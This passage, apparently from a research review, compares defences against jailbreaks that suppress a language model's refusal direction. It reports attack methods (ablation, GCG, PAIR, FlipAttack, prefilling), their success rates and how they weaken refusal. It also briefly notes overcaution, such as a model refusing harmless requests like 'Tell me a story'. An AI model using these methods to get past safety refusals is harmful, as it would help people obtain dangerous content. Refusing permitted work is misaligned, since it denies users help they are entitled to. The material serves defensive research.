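The model could also learn a shortcut during training. To save time, Yu and colleagues don't add the harmless component back at this stage, so ablated harmful activations have a component of exactly 0 along r, while the harmless ones have 0.8 and 2. A model could learn to refuse whenever the component is close to 0, which would teach it to recognise the ablation rather than harm. However, their test attack does add the harmless component back, so a model that relied on this shortcut would fail the test.

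### Do jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction?

ReFAT imitates real attacks only if real attacks weaken the refusal direction. To check this, Yu and colleagues ran the four jailbreak methods from the first section against Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Mistral and Gemma with 7 billion each. For the attacks that succeeded, they measured the average change each method caused in the activation at the end of the request. At nearly every layer, this change pointed away from the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with the reversed direction was significantly higher than that of a control direction computed from random splits of the same prompts.

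A similarity can be far above chance and still be small, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size. At a similarity of 0.3, for example, 91% of the movement's squared length would lie in other directions. The result is also partly expected, because a successful jailbreak makes the model treat a harmful request more like a harmless one, and the refusal direction is defined by the difference between the two.

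In a second, causal experiment, Yu and colleagues gave the models the successful jailbreak prompts again, but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests. In the three-number example, that would mean setting it to 6.4 whatever the attack had done. All four attacks almost entirely stopped working. The intervention didn't stop them by breaking the models, since it lowered Llama 3's MMLU score only from 65.9% to 65.5%.

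This shows that the attacks can't overcome a strong refusal signal. It is weaker evidence that they succeed by suppressing the refusal signal, because Arditi and colleagues had found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. An intervention that can make a model refuse almost any request would also block an attack that worked in some other way.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, provide some of the missing evidence. They measured six attacks and found that all of them reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction, by up to 83%. One attack, FlipAttack, reverses the order of the words in a request and asks the model to decode it. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with extra refusal training, it succeeded 82% of the time and suppressed the direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction cut the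 success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%, so the attack didn't fail just because the activations were disturbed. Together with the measured suppression, this is good evidence that FlipAttack works by suppressing the refusal direction in this model. However, this is one attack on one model, and the objection about overriding other mechanisms still applies.

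### Is ablation close to the worst disturbance?

Yu and colleagues claim that ablating the refusal direction approximates the worst disturbance an adversary could find within a size limit. For each request that a model refused, they added the refusal direction and 99 random vectors to the residual stream, one at a time, all with length 1. They ranked the vectors by how far each shifted the model from refusing toward complying, and the refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

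Random vectors are a weak baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the most damaging direction. If a small disturbance does damage in proportion to its component along that direction, a vector with a similarity of 0.05 would usually do more damage than any of the 99, but only 5% of the maximum damage. The right comparison is with disturbances optimised by gradient search, as in LAT, but Yu and colleagues don't report one.

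Their printed formulas also add the refusal direction where the argument requires subtracting it, and define the safety score as one log probability divided by another, which rises as refusal becomes less likely. These may be notation errors, but they make it unclear exactly what the ranking measured.

Using ablation as an attack provides better evidence. On all three untrained models, it succeeded more often than any of the four jailbreak methods, with success rates of 53.3% on Llama 3, 85.6% on Mistral and 92.8% on Gemma. Ablation is therefore a strong attack, though it may not be near the worst possible one.

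### Results of ReFAT

Yu and colleagues then compared ReFAT with other training methods on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. They averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.

| Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
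| Refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 43.9% |
| Embedding disturbances | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| LAT | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |

ReFAT and LAT are about equally good against ordinary jailbreaks, with LAT better against GCG and ReFAT better against PAIR. They differ much more under ablation, where LAT lowered the attack success rate by only 8 percentage points and ReFAT lowered it by 43. ReFAT also cut the success rate under ablation to 21.1% on Mistral and 18.8% on Gemma, with little loss of general ability.

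The LAT row is for a single model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. Yu and colleagues did not train their own LAT model and had no LAT versions of Mistral or Gemma. The rates also aren't comparable with those Sheshadri and colleagues reported, because the requests and judges differ.

Still, the LAT model depends surprisingly heavily on one direction, given that it was trained against optimised disturbances of its activations. One possible reason is that LAT's adversary can move an activation only as far as its limit ε, while ablation removes the whole component, however large. For example, moving (5, 5, 1) to (0.8, −0.6, 1) takes a disturbance of length 7, but training with ε = 2 would include none longer than 2. Another is that LAT disturbs only a few layers and only the prompt tokens. ReFAT's advantage under ablation is less surprising, because ReFAT trains the model on nearly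 the same intervention as the test.

Yu and colleagues found that the GCG prompts that still succeeded against the ReFAT model often made it answer in a different language or style. In one example, the model apologised in Italian for any offence and then supplied the harmful code in Italian. In another, it answered in slangy English. They suggest that the refusal direction reflected the standard English of the harmless prompts they used to compute it, and they recommend using more varied prompts. If they are right, training made refusal more robust for the kind of request it was trained on, but did not make it robust across different languages and styles.

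### A spare, wider or relocated pathway

A model that still refuses after ablation must be using something else, and there are at least three possibilities. It may have gained a spare pathway, a second route to refusal that works without the first. It may have a wider pathway, with one signal spread over many directions, so that removing one direction takes away only part of the signal. Or it may have a relocated pathway, meaning that refusal now depends on some other representation and the original direction no longer matters. These make different predictions about the direction that controlled refusal before training:

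| Change | Remove the original direction | Add the original direction to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Spare pathway | Model still refuses harmful requests | Model refuses |
| Wider pathway | Refusal weakens somewhat | Model refuses less reliably than before |
| Relocated pathway | Model still refuses harmful requests | Little effect |

ReFAT's 10.4% is consistent with all three explanations, if the wider pathway is wide enough. Adding the direction back after training would help distinguish the spare pathway from the relocated one, but Yu and colleagues don't report doing this.

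In the sample answers with the refusal direction ablated, both the original and the ReFAT model open with a friendly, compliant-sounding phrase. The original then gives harmful instructions, while the ReFAT model refuses. The direction still seems to control how the reply begins, and some other mechanism seems to produce the refusal a few words later. That looks more like a backup pathway than a relocated one, although the evidence is only a few printed examples.

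### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues proposed a related method, DeepRefusal, in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). According to Coalson and Hong, DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions, and also trains the model to recover when its reply begins by complying. It computes the direction once, before training. A model could therefore satisfy the training objective by representing refusal along a different direction, which DeepRefusal would never remove. ReFAT makes this harder by recomputing the direction every four steps.

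Coalson and Hong tested trained models by removing refusal directions found with two methods. The first is the difference in means, and the second is Wollschläger and colleagues' (2025) refusal direction optimisation, which uses gradients to find a direction that causes refusal when added and prevents it when removed. The table gives attack success rates on 200 harmful requests, first for the difference-in-means direction and then for the optimised direction.

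| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.5% / 63.5% | 92.0% / 93.0% | 91.0% / 93.0% | 60.0% / 44.0% |
| Refusal training with recovery examples | 1.0% / 6.5% | 2.0% / 16.0% | 1.5% / 4.5% | 42.5% / 22.5% |
| LAT | 7.0% / 3.0% | 51.5% / 23.5% | 56.5% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0% / 2.5% | 16.0% / 37.5% | 0.0% / 22.0% | 9.0% / 6.5% |
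| Fail-closed alignment | 1.5% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 17.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

On Llama 3, removing the optimised direction disabled DeepRefusal more than twice as often as removing the difference in means did. On the small Gemma 2 model, the rates were 22% and zero, respectively. This is consistent with DeepRefusal having moved part of the refusal mechanism to a direction that the difference in means misses.

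LAT's results vary widely between models. Its weakness on Llama 3 matches the 45% that Yu and colleagues found, but this is weak confirmation because Coalson and Hong also used released models where they could and may have tested the same one. On the larger Gemma 2 model, removing either direction barely affected the LAT version, so the Llama 3 result does not mean that LAT always leaves refusal dependent on one direction.

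Some of the low success rates for ablation may come from models that refuse too much. Llama 3 resisted ablation very well after refusal training with recovery examples (replies that begin harmfully and turn into refusals), but it answered only 26% of harmless requests that look dangerous, down from 98%. On the larger Gemma 2 model, the same training left the answer rate at 100%, and ablation worked 42.5% of the time.

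### Fail-closed alignment

Engineers call a safety mechanism fail-open if a fault switches it off and fail-closed if a fault leaves it on. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, because suppressing one direction is usually enough to disable it, even though several directions are involved. To build a model that fails closed, they repeat refusal-ablation training ten times and keep every earlier direction removed:

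1. Use refusal direction optimisation to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Add it to the list of directions found so far.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while removing all the directions on the list, at every layer and token.
4. On 4,700 harmless requests, keep the model's predictions close to the original's, using the KL loss and no ablation.

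To remove several directions at once, they compute a set of perpendicular directions that spans the list and subtract the activation's component along each. If the first two directions were (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), removing both from the activation (5, 5, 1) would leave (0.8, −0.6, 0). A model with three-number activations would then have only one dimension left for refusal, but a model with 4,096 dimensions still has 4,086 after ten removals.

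This method had an average attack success rate of 1.6% across five models and six jailbreaks, compared with 2.1% for LAT, 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 4.5% for embedding disturbances. The difference from LAT is not statistically significant (p = 0.051). The advantage under ablation, shown in the last row of the table above, is clearer. The method also left the models more willing to answer harmless requests.

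The approach leaves Llama 3 vulnerable to prefilling attacks. When Coalson and Hong wrote the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply for the model, the fail-closed Llama 3 completed 83.5 to 87.5% of the harmful answers. The same attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on both Gemma 2 models and on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama 3, the extra directions mostly don't stop an answer that has already started.

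### Are the directions independent?

Coalson and Hong claim that their models learn several refusal directions that work independently. Their most detailed evidence comes from Llama 3.

First they added each of the ten directions to the activations on 200 harmless requests. With five of the directions, the model answered fewer than 80% of the requests, and with three of those, fewer than 10%. In the two Gemma 2 models, two directions each lowered the share answered below 10%. Next they removed one direction, then two, and so on up to all ten, and measured the attack success rate on 200 harmful requests. It rose only from 0% to 1%.

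They compared this with a version of the training that removes only the newest direction at each round, so the model can go back to using earlier ones. Like the first version, it learned several directions that can trigger refusal, including five that lowered the answer rate below 80%. But as they removed its ten directions cumulatively, the attack success rate climbed from 0% to 97%, whereas the first version kept refusing with all ten removed. This comparison is relevant to ReFAT, which also removes only the current direction, although ReFAT recomputes it far more often.

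The comparison also shows that adding a direction is a poor test of independence, since the version without redundancy passed it too. Joad and colleagues found that 11 different directions have much the same effect on refusal rates, which suggests that the test may fail because several directions feed the same later mechanism and adding any of them triggers it.

The removal test is harder to pass, but it doesn't show that the ten directions can substitute for one another. If the model still refuses 99% of harmful requests with all ten removed, then something outside the ten is enough to produce refusal. When Coalson and Hong removed only the first three, that unidentified mechanism could have produced all the refusals, and the remaining seven directions might have contributed nothing. They could test a single direction by disabling the other nine and the unidentified mechanism, then checking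 whether the model still refuses, but someone would have to find the mechanism first.

The tenth round of fine-tuning trained the model to refuse with all ten directions removed, so the 1% result mainly shows that this training succeeded and carried over to new requests. The model can refuse without any of the ten directions, and in that sense it has a spare pathway, but researchers don't know what the pathway is.

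On harmful requests, the first five directions had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with Llama 3's ordinary activations, two to three times as high as on harmless ones. The last five had similarities near zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds push refusal into nonlinear mechanisms that their method can't find. Further tests found a small but statistically reliable difference between harmful and harmless requests for eight of the ten directions, so at least three of the last five still carry a faint signal.

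Coalson and Hong also measured how far jailbreaks suppress the first five directions. GCG lowered each by 10 to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered the first two by 53 to 58% and the other three by 25 to 45%. These attacks weaken all five directions but don't eliminate any of them, and the model still refuses with what remains. Coalson and Hong conclude, less accurately, that no attack suppresses all the directions at once.

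### Conflicting results for ReFAT

Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its published results. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did retrain it, along with LAT and several other defences, on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each defence with its default settings and three random seeds, and attacked each trained model in five ways.

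The main attack edits the weights so that no layer can write along the difference-in-means direction, which has much the same effect as ablating it everywhere. The attacker also picks the layer whose direction works best. An automatic grader then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full compliance), so lower is safer. The table shows average scores over the eight models.

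| Training | Removing the refusal direction | Prefilling | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.455 | 0.339 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.503 | 0.586 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.003 | 0.225 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.083 |

ReFAT made the models more vulnerable, including to the attack it was designed to resist. This contradicts the results of Yu and colleagues, and it isn't clear why. The stronger attack might explain why ReFAT didn't protect the models, but not why they did worse than models without it. The prefilling scores suggest that the fine-tuning weakened refusal generally in these experiments, since prefilling doesn't touch the refusal direction. A difference in implementation could be the cause.

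Poor settings are a less likely explanation, at least on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, where Brugere and colleagues searched 100 versions of ReFAT and the best three still scored 0.60 to 0.67 under ablation, compared with 0.80 for the original. Their result calls for some caution because they developed a competing method. But one group could not reproduce ReFAT and another found that it backfires, so the 10.4% on Llama 3 should be treated as the result of one set of training runs rather than an established property of the method.

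LAT almost eliminated successful prefilling attacks and barely changed the average score under ablation, consistent with the earlier Llama 3 figures. One of the eight averages is misleading, though. After LAT, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 0.003 under ablation because it had started refusing almost everything, including 87% of harmless requests. Qwen 2.5 scored 0.61 after LAT, compared with 0.80 for the original model.

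### Hiding the direction

INSEP starts from a different idea. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment let the attacker find a refusal direction and train the model to cope without it. Brugere and colleagues instead train the model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the difference-in-means direction, which leaves the attacker with a nearly useless estimate. For activations with components p along the direction, they minimise

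separability = (mean of p on harmful − mean of p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

In the three-number example, the harmful components are 7 and 5.8 and the harmless ones are 0.8 and 2. The means differ by 5 and each variance is 0.36, so the separability is 5² / (0.36 + 0.36), or about 35. Doubling every activation would leave this number unchanged, so the model can't reduce it by rescaling them. Other loss terms keep the model refusing what it refused before and answering what it answered before.

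After training, a linear classifier along the difference-in-means direction in the Llama 3.2 model distinguished harmful from harmless requests only about as well as chance. Its AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.997 to 0.488. But a different direction, which takes the spread of the activations into account, still separated the requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. Removing this second direction didn't disable refusal either. It gave a harm score of only 0.036, compared with 0.395 for removing the corresponding direction from the original model.

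This is the clearest case of a relocated pathway. The difference-in-means direction no longer separates harmful from harmless requests, and the direction that still does isn't the one that controls refusal. Brugere and colleagues think this second direction reflects the content of the prompt, because it already separates the requests at the untrained model's first layer, before any processing related to refusal. A linear probe would find it easily, even though the model doesn't seem to use it to refuse.

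They don't know where the refusal mechanism went and did not test an attacker who optimises a direction on the defended model. That test could matter because, on the fail-closed Llama 3, removing the difference-in-means direction never worked as an attack, but removing the optimised direction worked 17% of the time.

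## What makes a representation concept-like rather than only hard to disturb

Attack success rates measure how hard it is to push a model into misbehaving, but not whether the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones where a person would. Training can improve a model's resistance to attacks without improving that separation.

### Distance to a decision boundary

A decision boundary is the surface in activation space where a model switches from one behaviour to another, such as from refusing to answering. The perturbation resistance of an activation is its distance to the nearest boundary, or in other words the length of the smallest disturbance that changes what the model does. For a linear readout with the score w · x + b, it is

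resistance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

The probe in the first section scored the harmful activation (5, 5, 1) at 3.1. Because w had length 1, the resistance was also 3.1. The shortest route to the boundary runs along w.

A whole network has curved boundaries and no such formula, so researchers estimate its resistance by attacking it. A successful disturbance of length 2 proves that the resistance is at most 2. A failed attack proves much less, because the search may have missed a disturbance that works. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained a small language model against a one-step attack on its embeddings. The model's loss was 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under a ten-step one. Training had made the one-step search fail without making the model robust. In later experiments, Elimadi therefore accepted a model as robust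 only if its loss was nearly the same under both attacks.

### Five tests

A concept-like representation tracks a distinction that people draw. There is no standard way to check this, but most of the checks that researchers use fall under five tests:

1. Decodable: a simple classifier can read the distinction from the activation, including on inputs that played no part in the classifier's training.
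2. Causally used: changing the representation changes the behaviour that should depend on the distinction.
3. Selective: the representation responds to the concept itself, and not to a keyword, tone or format that usually comes with it. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is different, since it is a score for a probe.)
4. Stable: the same representation does the job when the wording, context or language changes.
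5. Nameable: people who look at the inputs that activate it most strongly can say what those inputs have in common.

*AdaptiveK* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, defines interpretable features as ones that match coherent concepts people understand, and do so consistently across contexts. This definition is close to the last two tests. The paper describes two ways to name a feature. One is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and the other is to compute which words it makes the model more or less likely to produce. One feature in a Gemma model specialised in titles.

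The refusal direction of an ordinary chat model passes some of these tests and fails others. It is decodable, because harmful and harmless requests differ along it. The model also uses it, because removing it stops most safety refusals. It isn't clearly selective, because harmful requests are also the ones that models refuse, so the direction can mix the two. Its stability is doubtful too, because Yu and colleagues suspect their version reflected the standard English of their prompts. The direction has a name, but people named it after the prompts that produced it without first checking what else activates it.

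INSEP, the method that hides the refusal direction, produced a direction with a different weakness. The direction separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but the model doesn't seem to use it when refusing.

None of the five tests depends on the distance to a decision boundary, so a representation can pass all of them and still be easy to disturb, or fail several and be very hard to disturb.

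### A shortcut that survives attack

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (c, s). The number c is 1 if a request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless, and it is always right. The number s is 3 if the request contains an alarming keyword and −3 if it doesn't. The two have the same sign in 95% of cases. Their signs differ when someone asks for something dangerous in bland language or asks a history question about bombs.

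Now let an adversary add a disturbance of length up to 2, and compare a readout that uses the sign of c with one that uses the sign of s:

| Readout | No disturbance | Worst disturbance of length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of c | 100% | 0% |
| Sign of s | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of c, after multiplying c by 4 | 100% | 100% |

The readout of c has a resistance of 1, so the adversary can always flip it. The adversary can never flip the readout of s, which has a resistance of 3, so that readout's error rate stays at 5%.

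Under attack, no readout of these two numbers, linear or not, can exceed the 95% accuracy that the shortcut already achieves. The activation (1, 3) belongs to a harmful request with a keyword, and (−1, 3) to a harmless one with a keyword. They are exactly 2 apart, so the adversary can turn either into the other. A readout that classifies both correctly when they are undisturbed therefore gets both wrong under attack. The same is true of (1, −3) and (−1, −3).

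A small weight on errors under attack is enough for training to favor the shortcut. If those errors have weight α and ordinary errors have weight 1 − α, the readout of c has a weighted average accuracy of 1 − α and the shortcut has 95%, so the shortcut scores higher once α exceeds 5%. Elimadi's experiments used weights of 20% and 50%.

A model that switched to the shortcut would also be easy to misread. Its activation would still contain c, so a probe would detect harmfulness with 100% accuracy even though the model's behaviour depended entirely on keywords.

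The last row of the table shows that a model can also become robust by scaling up c. If the layers before the disturbance multiply c by 4, a harmful request with a keyword has the activation (4, 3). The resistance of the c readout rises from 1 to 4, and the readout is right every time, with or without the attack. LAT can reach this solution because it trains the earlier layers as well as the later ones. A long enough training run might find it, since it makes fewer mistakes than the shortcut. But scaling makes the model harder to disturb without changing what it represents, because c carries the same information as before.

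Making the limit proportional to the length of the activations stops a model from gaining robustness by stretching every component equally, but not by stretching only one. The original activations have length √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, so a limit of 2 is 63% of their length. Stretching the first component from 1 to 4 increases the length to √(4² + 3²) = 5. The limit then rises to 63% of 5, or 3.16, which is still less than 4.

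This invented example favours the shortcut by making it three times as strong as the concept. If both had strength 1, the adversary could flip either one and the shortcut would have no advantage. But there is some evidence that robust training favours strong signals. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained a toy network to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Thirty features had values of up to 6, and the other 70 had values of up to 0.2. The adversary could disturb the input by 10% of its average length, which is roughly 1 or more, about five times the largest value of a weak feature.

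The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity (the share of features that are zero in a typical input). With ordinary training, the network kept all 100 features at two of the four levels. The weak features were only faint compared with the disturbance, not misleading, so training would presumably also have dropped a concept that people cared about if it had been among them. Elimadi acknowledges that reconstructing random numbers is very different from classifying real data.

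The R2D2 model tends to refuse commands such as "Tell me a story". This may be the closest example of a keyword shortcut in a real chat model, although ordinary refusal training on the same data might also have produced these refusals.

### The argument from image classifiers

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers have approximately invertible representations, so one can roughly recover an image from its activation. People can also use these representations to directly visualise and manipulate the image's important features. Robust training might do something similar for refusal.

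Whether the result should carry over to LAT depends on why it holds for images. One line of reasoning suggests that it shouldn't carry over automatically:

1. Robust image classifiers learn features that people recognise.
2. They do so because people's judgements also ignore small changes to pixels.
3. LAT disturbs activations, and people have no judgements about which activations near a given one mean the same thing.
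4. So the reason that robust training favours recognisable features in images is missing from LAT.

Engstrom and colleagues provide evidence for step 1. Step 2 is an interpretation of that evidence, and steps 3 and 4 are inferences not based on any experiment.

Step 2 draws on how researchers define an attack on an image. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that the model misclassifies although a person would still classify it correctly. The disturbance is kept small enough that people don't change their answer, so training a classifier to ignore such disturbances should remove features that people don't rely on. This fits an influential account by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), summarised by Elimadi, that image models use some patterns that predict the label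 on normal images but don't survive small disturbances.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a pattern could survive small pixel changes and still be one that people never notice. Stevinson and colleagues also argue that robustness depends partly on how the network represents a feature. The same feature can be robust if the network represents it perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them. If this is right, robust training selects features partly by how the network arranges them internally, regardless of what people perceive.

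The shortcut example illustrates step 3, since (1, 3) and (−1, 3) are within the limit of each other but have opposite meanings. People can look at two photographs and agree that both show a dog, but they can't look at two lists of 4,096 numbers and agree that both represent a dangerous request. Researchers choose LAT's limit by trial and error, so nothing guarantees that activations within it share a meaning.

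A person can judge that a model should still refuse a harmful request when an adversary disturbs its activations, because the text of the request hasn't changed. But that human label settles only what the model should output, not which features it should use to get there. Refusal training without an adversary uses the same labels. In LAT, the adversary makes training favour some of the features that fit those labels over others, and in the shortcut example it favours the keyword even though the labels match c perfectly. People also don't always write the labels themselves. In the jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, one language model wrote the harmful requests, starting from examples in AdvBench, and another wrote the refusals.

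A stronger reply is that the middle layers of a network already represent abstract concepts, so a small distance there corresponds to a small difference in meaning. Sheshadri and colleagues use a version of this claim to motivate LAT, citing earlier work rather than testing it. Image classifiers provide some support for it. When Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers from different random seeds, the directions for the classes formed similar patterns each time, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. So distances between activations aren't arbitrary. But this also means that a fairly small disturbance can change the representation of a cat into that of a dog, and people care about that distinction. An adversary can also combine features in ways that real inputs never do, and it isn't clear that people's sense of similarity applies to those combinations.

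The argument applies only partly to ReFAT, because ReFAT removes a direction that people can name. The model loses the main signal that separates harmful from harmless requests, which is much easier to describe than an optimised disturbance. But the name describes only what training removes. The model could replace that signal with c, with the keyword, or with something that nobody has a word for, and any replacement that worked would satisfy the training objective equally well.

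The image result is therefore weak evidence about LAT. LAT may still produce features that people can recognise, but researchers would have to look at the features to find out.

### Superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a link between robustness and readable features that doesn't depend on human perception. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap, and each overlap makes the layer slightly easier to attack. If robust training reduces superposition, the remaining features should be harder to attack and easier to tell apart. This could hold for language models even though people have no perceptual judgements about activations.

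Stevinson and colleagues write the effect as an equation. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, then reading feature j from the activation h gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

This sum is called interference, and it is small on normal inputs because most features are inactive. An attacker can make it larger by raising many features slightly. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. Raising one of them by 1 changes the reading of j by 0.05. Raising all 100 by 0.1 is a disturbance of the same length, because √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, but it changes the reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, ten times as much.

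The first evidence came from toy networks like the one described above. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that a network's vulnerability to small disturbances closely followed the number of features it packed into each dimension. They hesitated to say how much this explains in practice, since there are good theories of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition. They also tried adversarial training to reduce superposition, but eliminating it took disturbances 80% as long as the input.

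Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger attack and found the same relationship. Training against disturbances 10% as long as the input lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average without adversarial training as with it. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

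Stevinson and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack. They trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in its favour, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it had a third as many, attacks succeeded, and the disturbances had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted from the overlaps between features.

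Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the output of larger image classifiers. An attack that changed the classifier's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". With ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted such side effects with a correlation of 0.89, which fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional classifier was an extreme case, with only 59% accuracy on normal images compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one. Superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that it is necessary, and other weaknesses may matter more in large models.

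It is less certain that robust training reduces superposition outside toy networks. Nobody can count the features of a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18, an image classifier. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation, but that isn't very strong evidence against other explanations.

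In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can either raise or lower the effective number of features in a network. They calculated this number with the effective-rank formula, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is each latent's share of the total activation. Adversarial training as much as doubled the number on two-class image tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while those without it have to drop some features.

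This makes it hard to predict whether LAT adds or removes features. Predicting text is far more complicated than sorting images into ten classes, which suggests that a language model would lose features. But refusal training teaches something close to a two-class distinction to a network with thousands of dimensions, which suggests that it would gain some. Even a clear reduction in superposition would not show that the surviving features match human concepts. In the experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training reduced superposition by keeping the strongest features.

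### Are robust language models easier to read?

Elimadi comes closest to answering this question with an experiment on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Elimadi trained one copy normally on a billion tokens of web text. A second copy trained on the same text in the same order, but half of its loss came from ten-step attacks on the token embeddings, limited to 10% of the embeddings' average length. This is adversarial training on the input side rather than LAT on the middle layers.

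The main task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ring to" with the name that appears only once. Both copies got more than 99% of these right, so differences in ability don't explain any internal differences. Elimadi then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering block 8 of the 12-layer model.

Elimadi also looked for the circuit behind the behaviour, which is the smallest set of connections between the model's components that can reproduce it. This involves keeping the most important connections, replacing the values passing through all the others with values from a prompt with the names swapped, and measuring how much of the normal behaviour remains.

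| Measurement | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 1.160 | 1.129 |
| Latents active on the name task | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Connections needed to recover 70% of the behaviour | 512 | 1,000 |
| Connections needed to recover 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Connections needed to recover 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Connections needed to recover 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

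The autoencoder result is consistent but small, with error falling by 2.65%. The robust copy used 26% fewer latents on the task, and reproducing nearly all of its behaviour took far fewer connections. A rough version of the behaviour took fewer connections in the normal copy, so which copy is simpler depends on how exact the explanation has to be. The robust copy's advantage at 90% and 95% of the behaviour also appeared with weaker attacks and with different web text. On a second task, predicting a later year, the robust copy used 36% fewer latents, but it had also become worse at the task, which alone might explain the difference.

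These results bear on only some of the five tests. They suggest that the robust model's features are easier to separate and that a smaller part of the network causes the behaviour. As a rough test of selectivity, Elimadi also removed the 100 most important latents one at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions in general. The result was inconclusive, because removing the robust model's latents had smaller side effects on average with two of the three autoencoder seeds and larger ones with the third.

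The number of active latents doesn't show whether people can name them. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), combining several autoencoders increased the number of active latents, yet the combined latents scored higher on automated interpretability, in which language models assess how interpretable each latent is. Elimadi cites a benchmark in which better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably make autoencoders more useful for practical interpretability tasks. Elimadi also cites a study that found that small changes to an input can alter the concepts an autoencoder appears to find while barely changing the language model's own activations.

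As of October 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of how nameable a language model's features are before and after LAT. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) uses both LAT and sparse autoencoders, but as competing defences. Its autoencoder defence compares the activations of a harmful request on its own with those of the same words inside a jailbreak, finds the latents that change, and pushes them back while the model runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, this was about as safe as LAT and did less damage to the model's general usefulness, but on the other three models LAT reached a higher level of safety.

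Effective steering often required changing tens to hundreds of latents. If jailbreaks act on that many features at once, a single "harmfulness" or "refusal" feature in a LAT-trained model would explain only a small part of what the training had to defend.

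## The refusal representation after latent adversarial training

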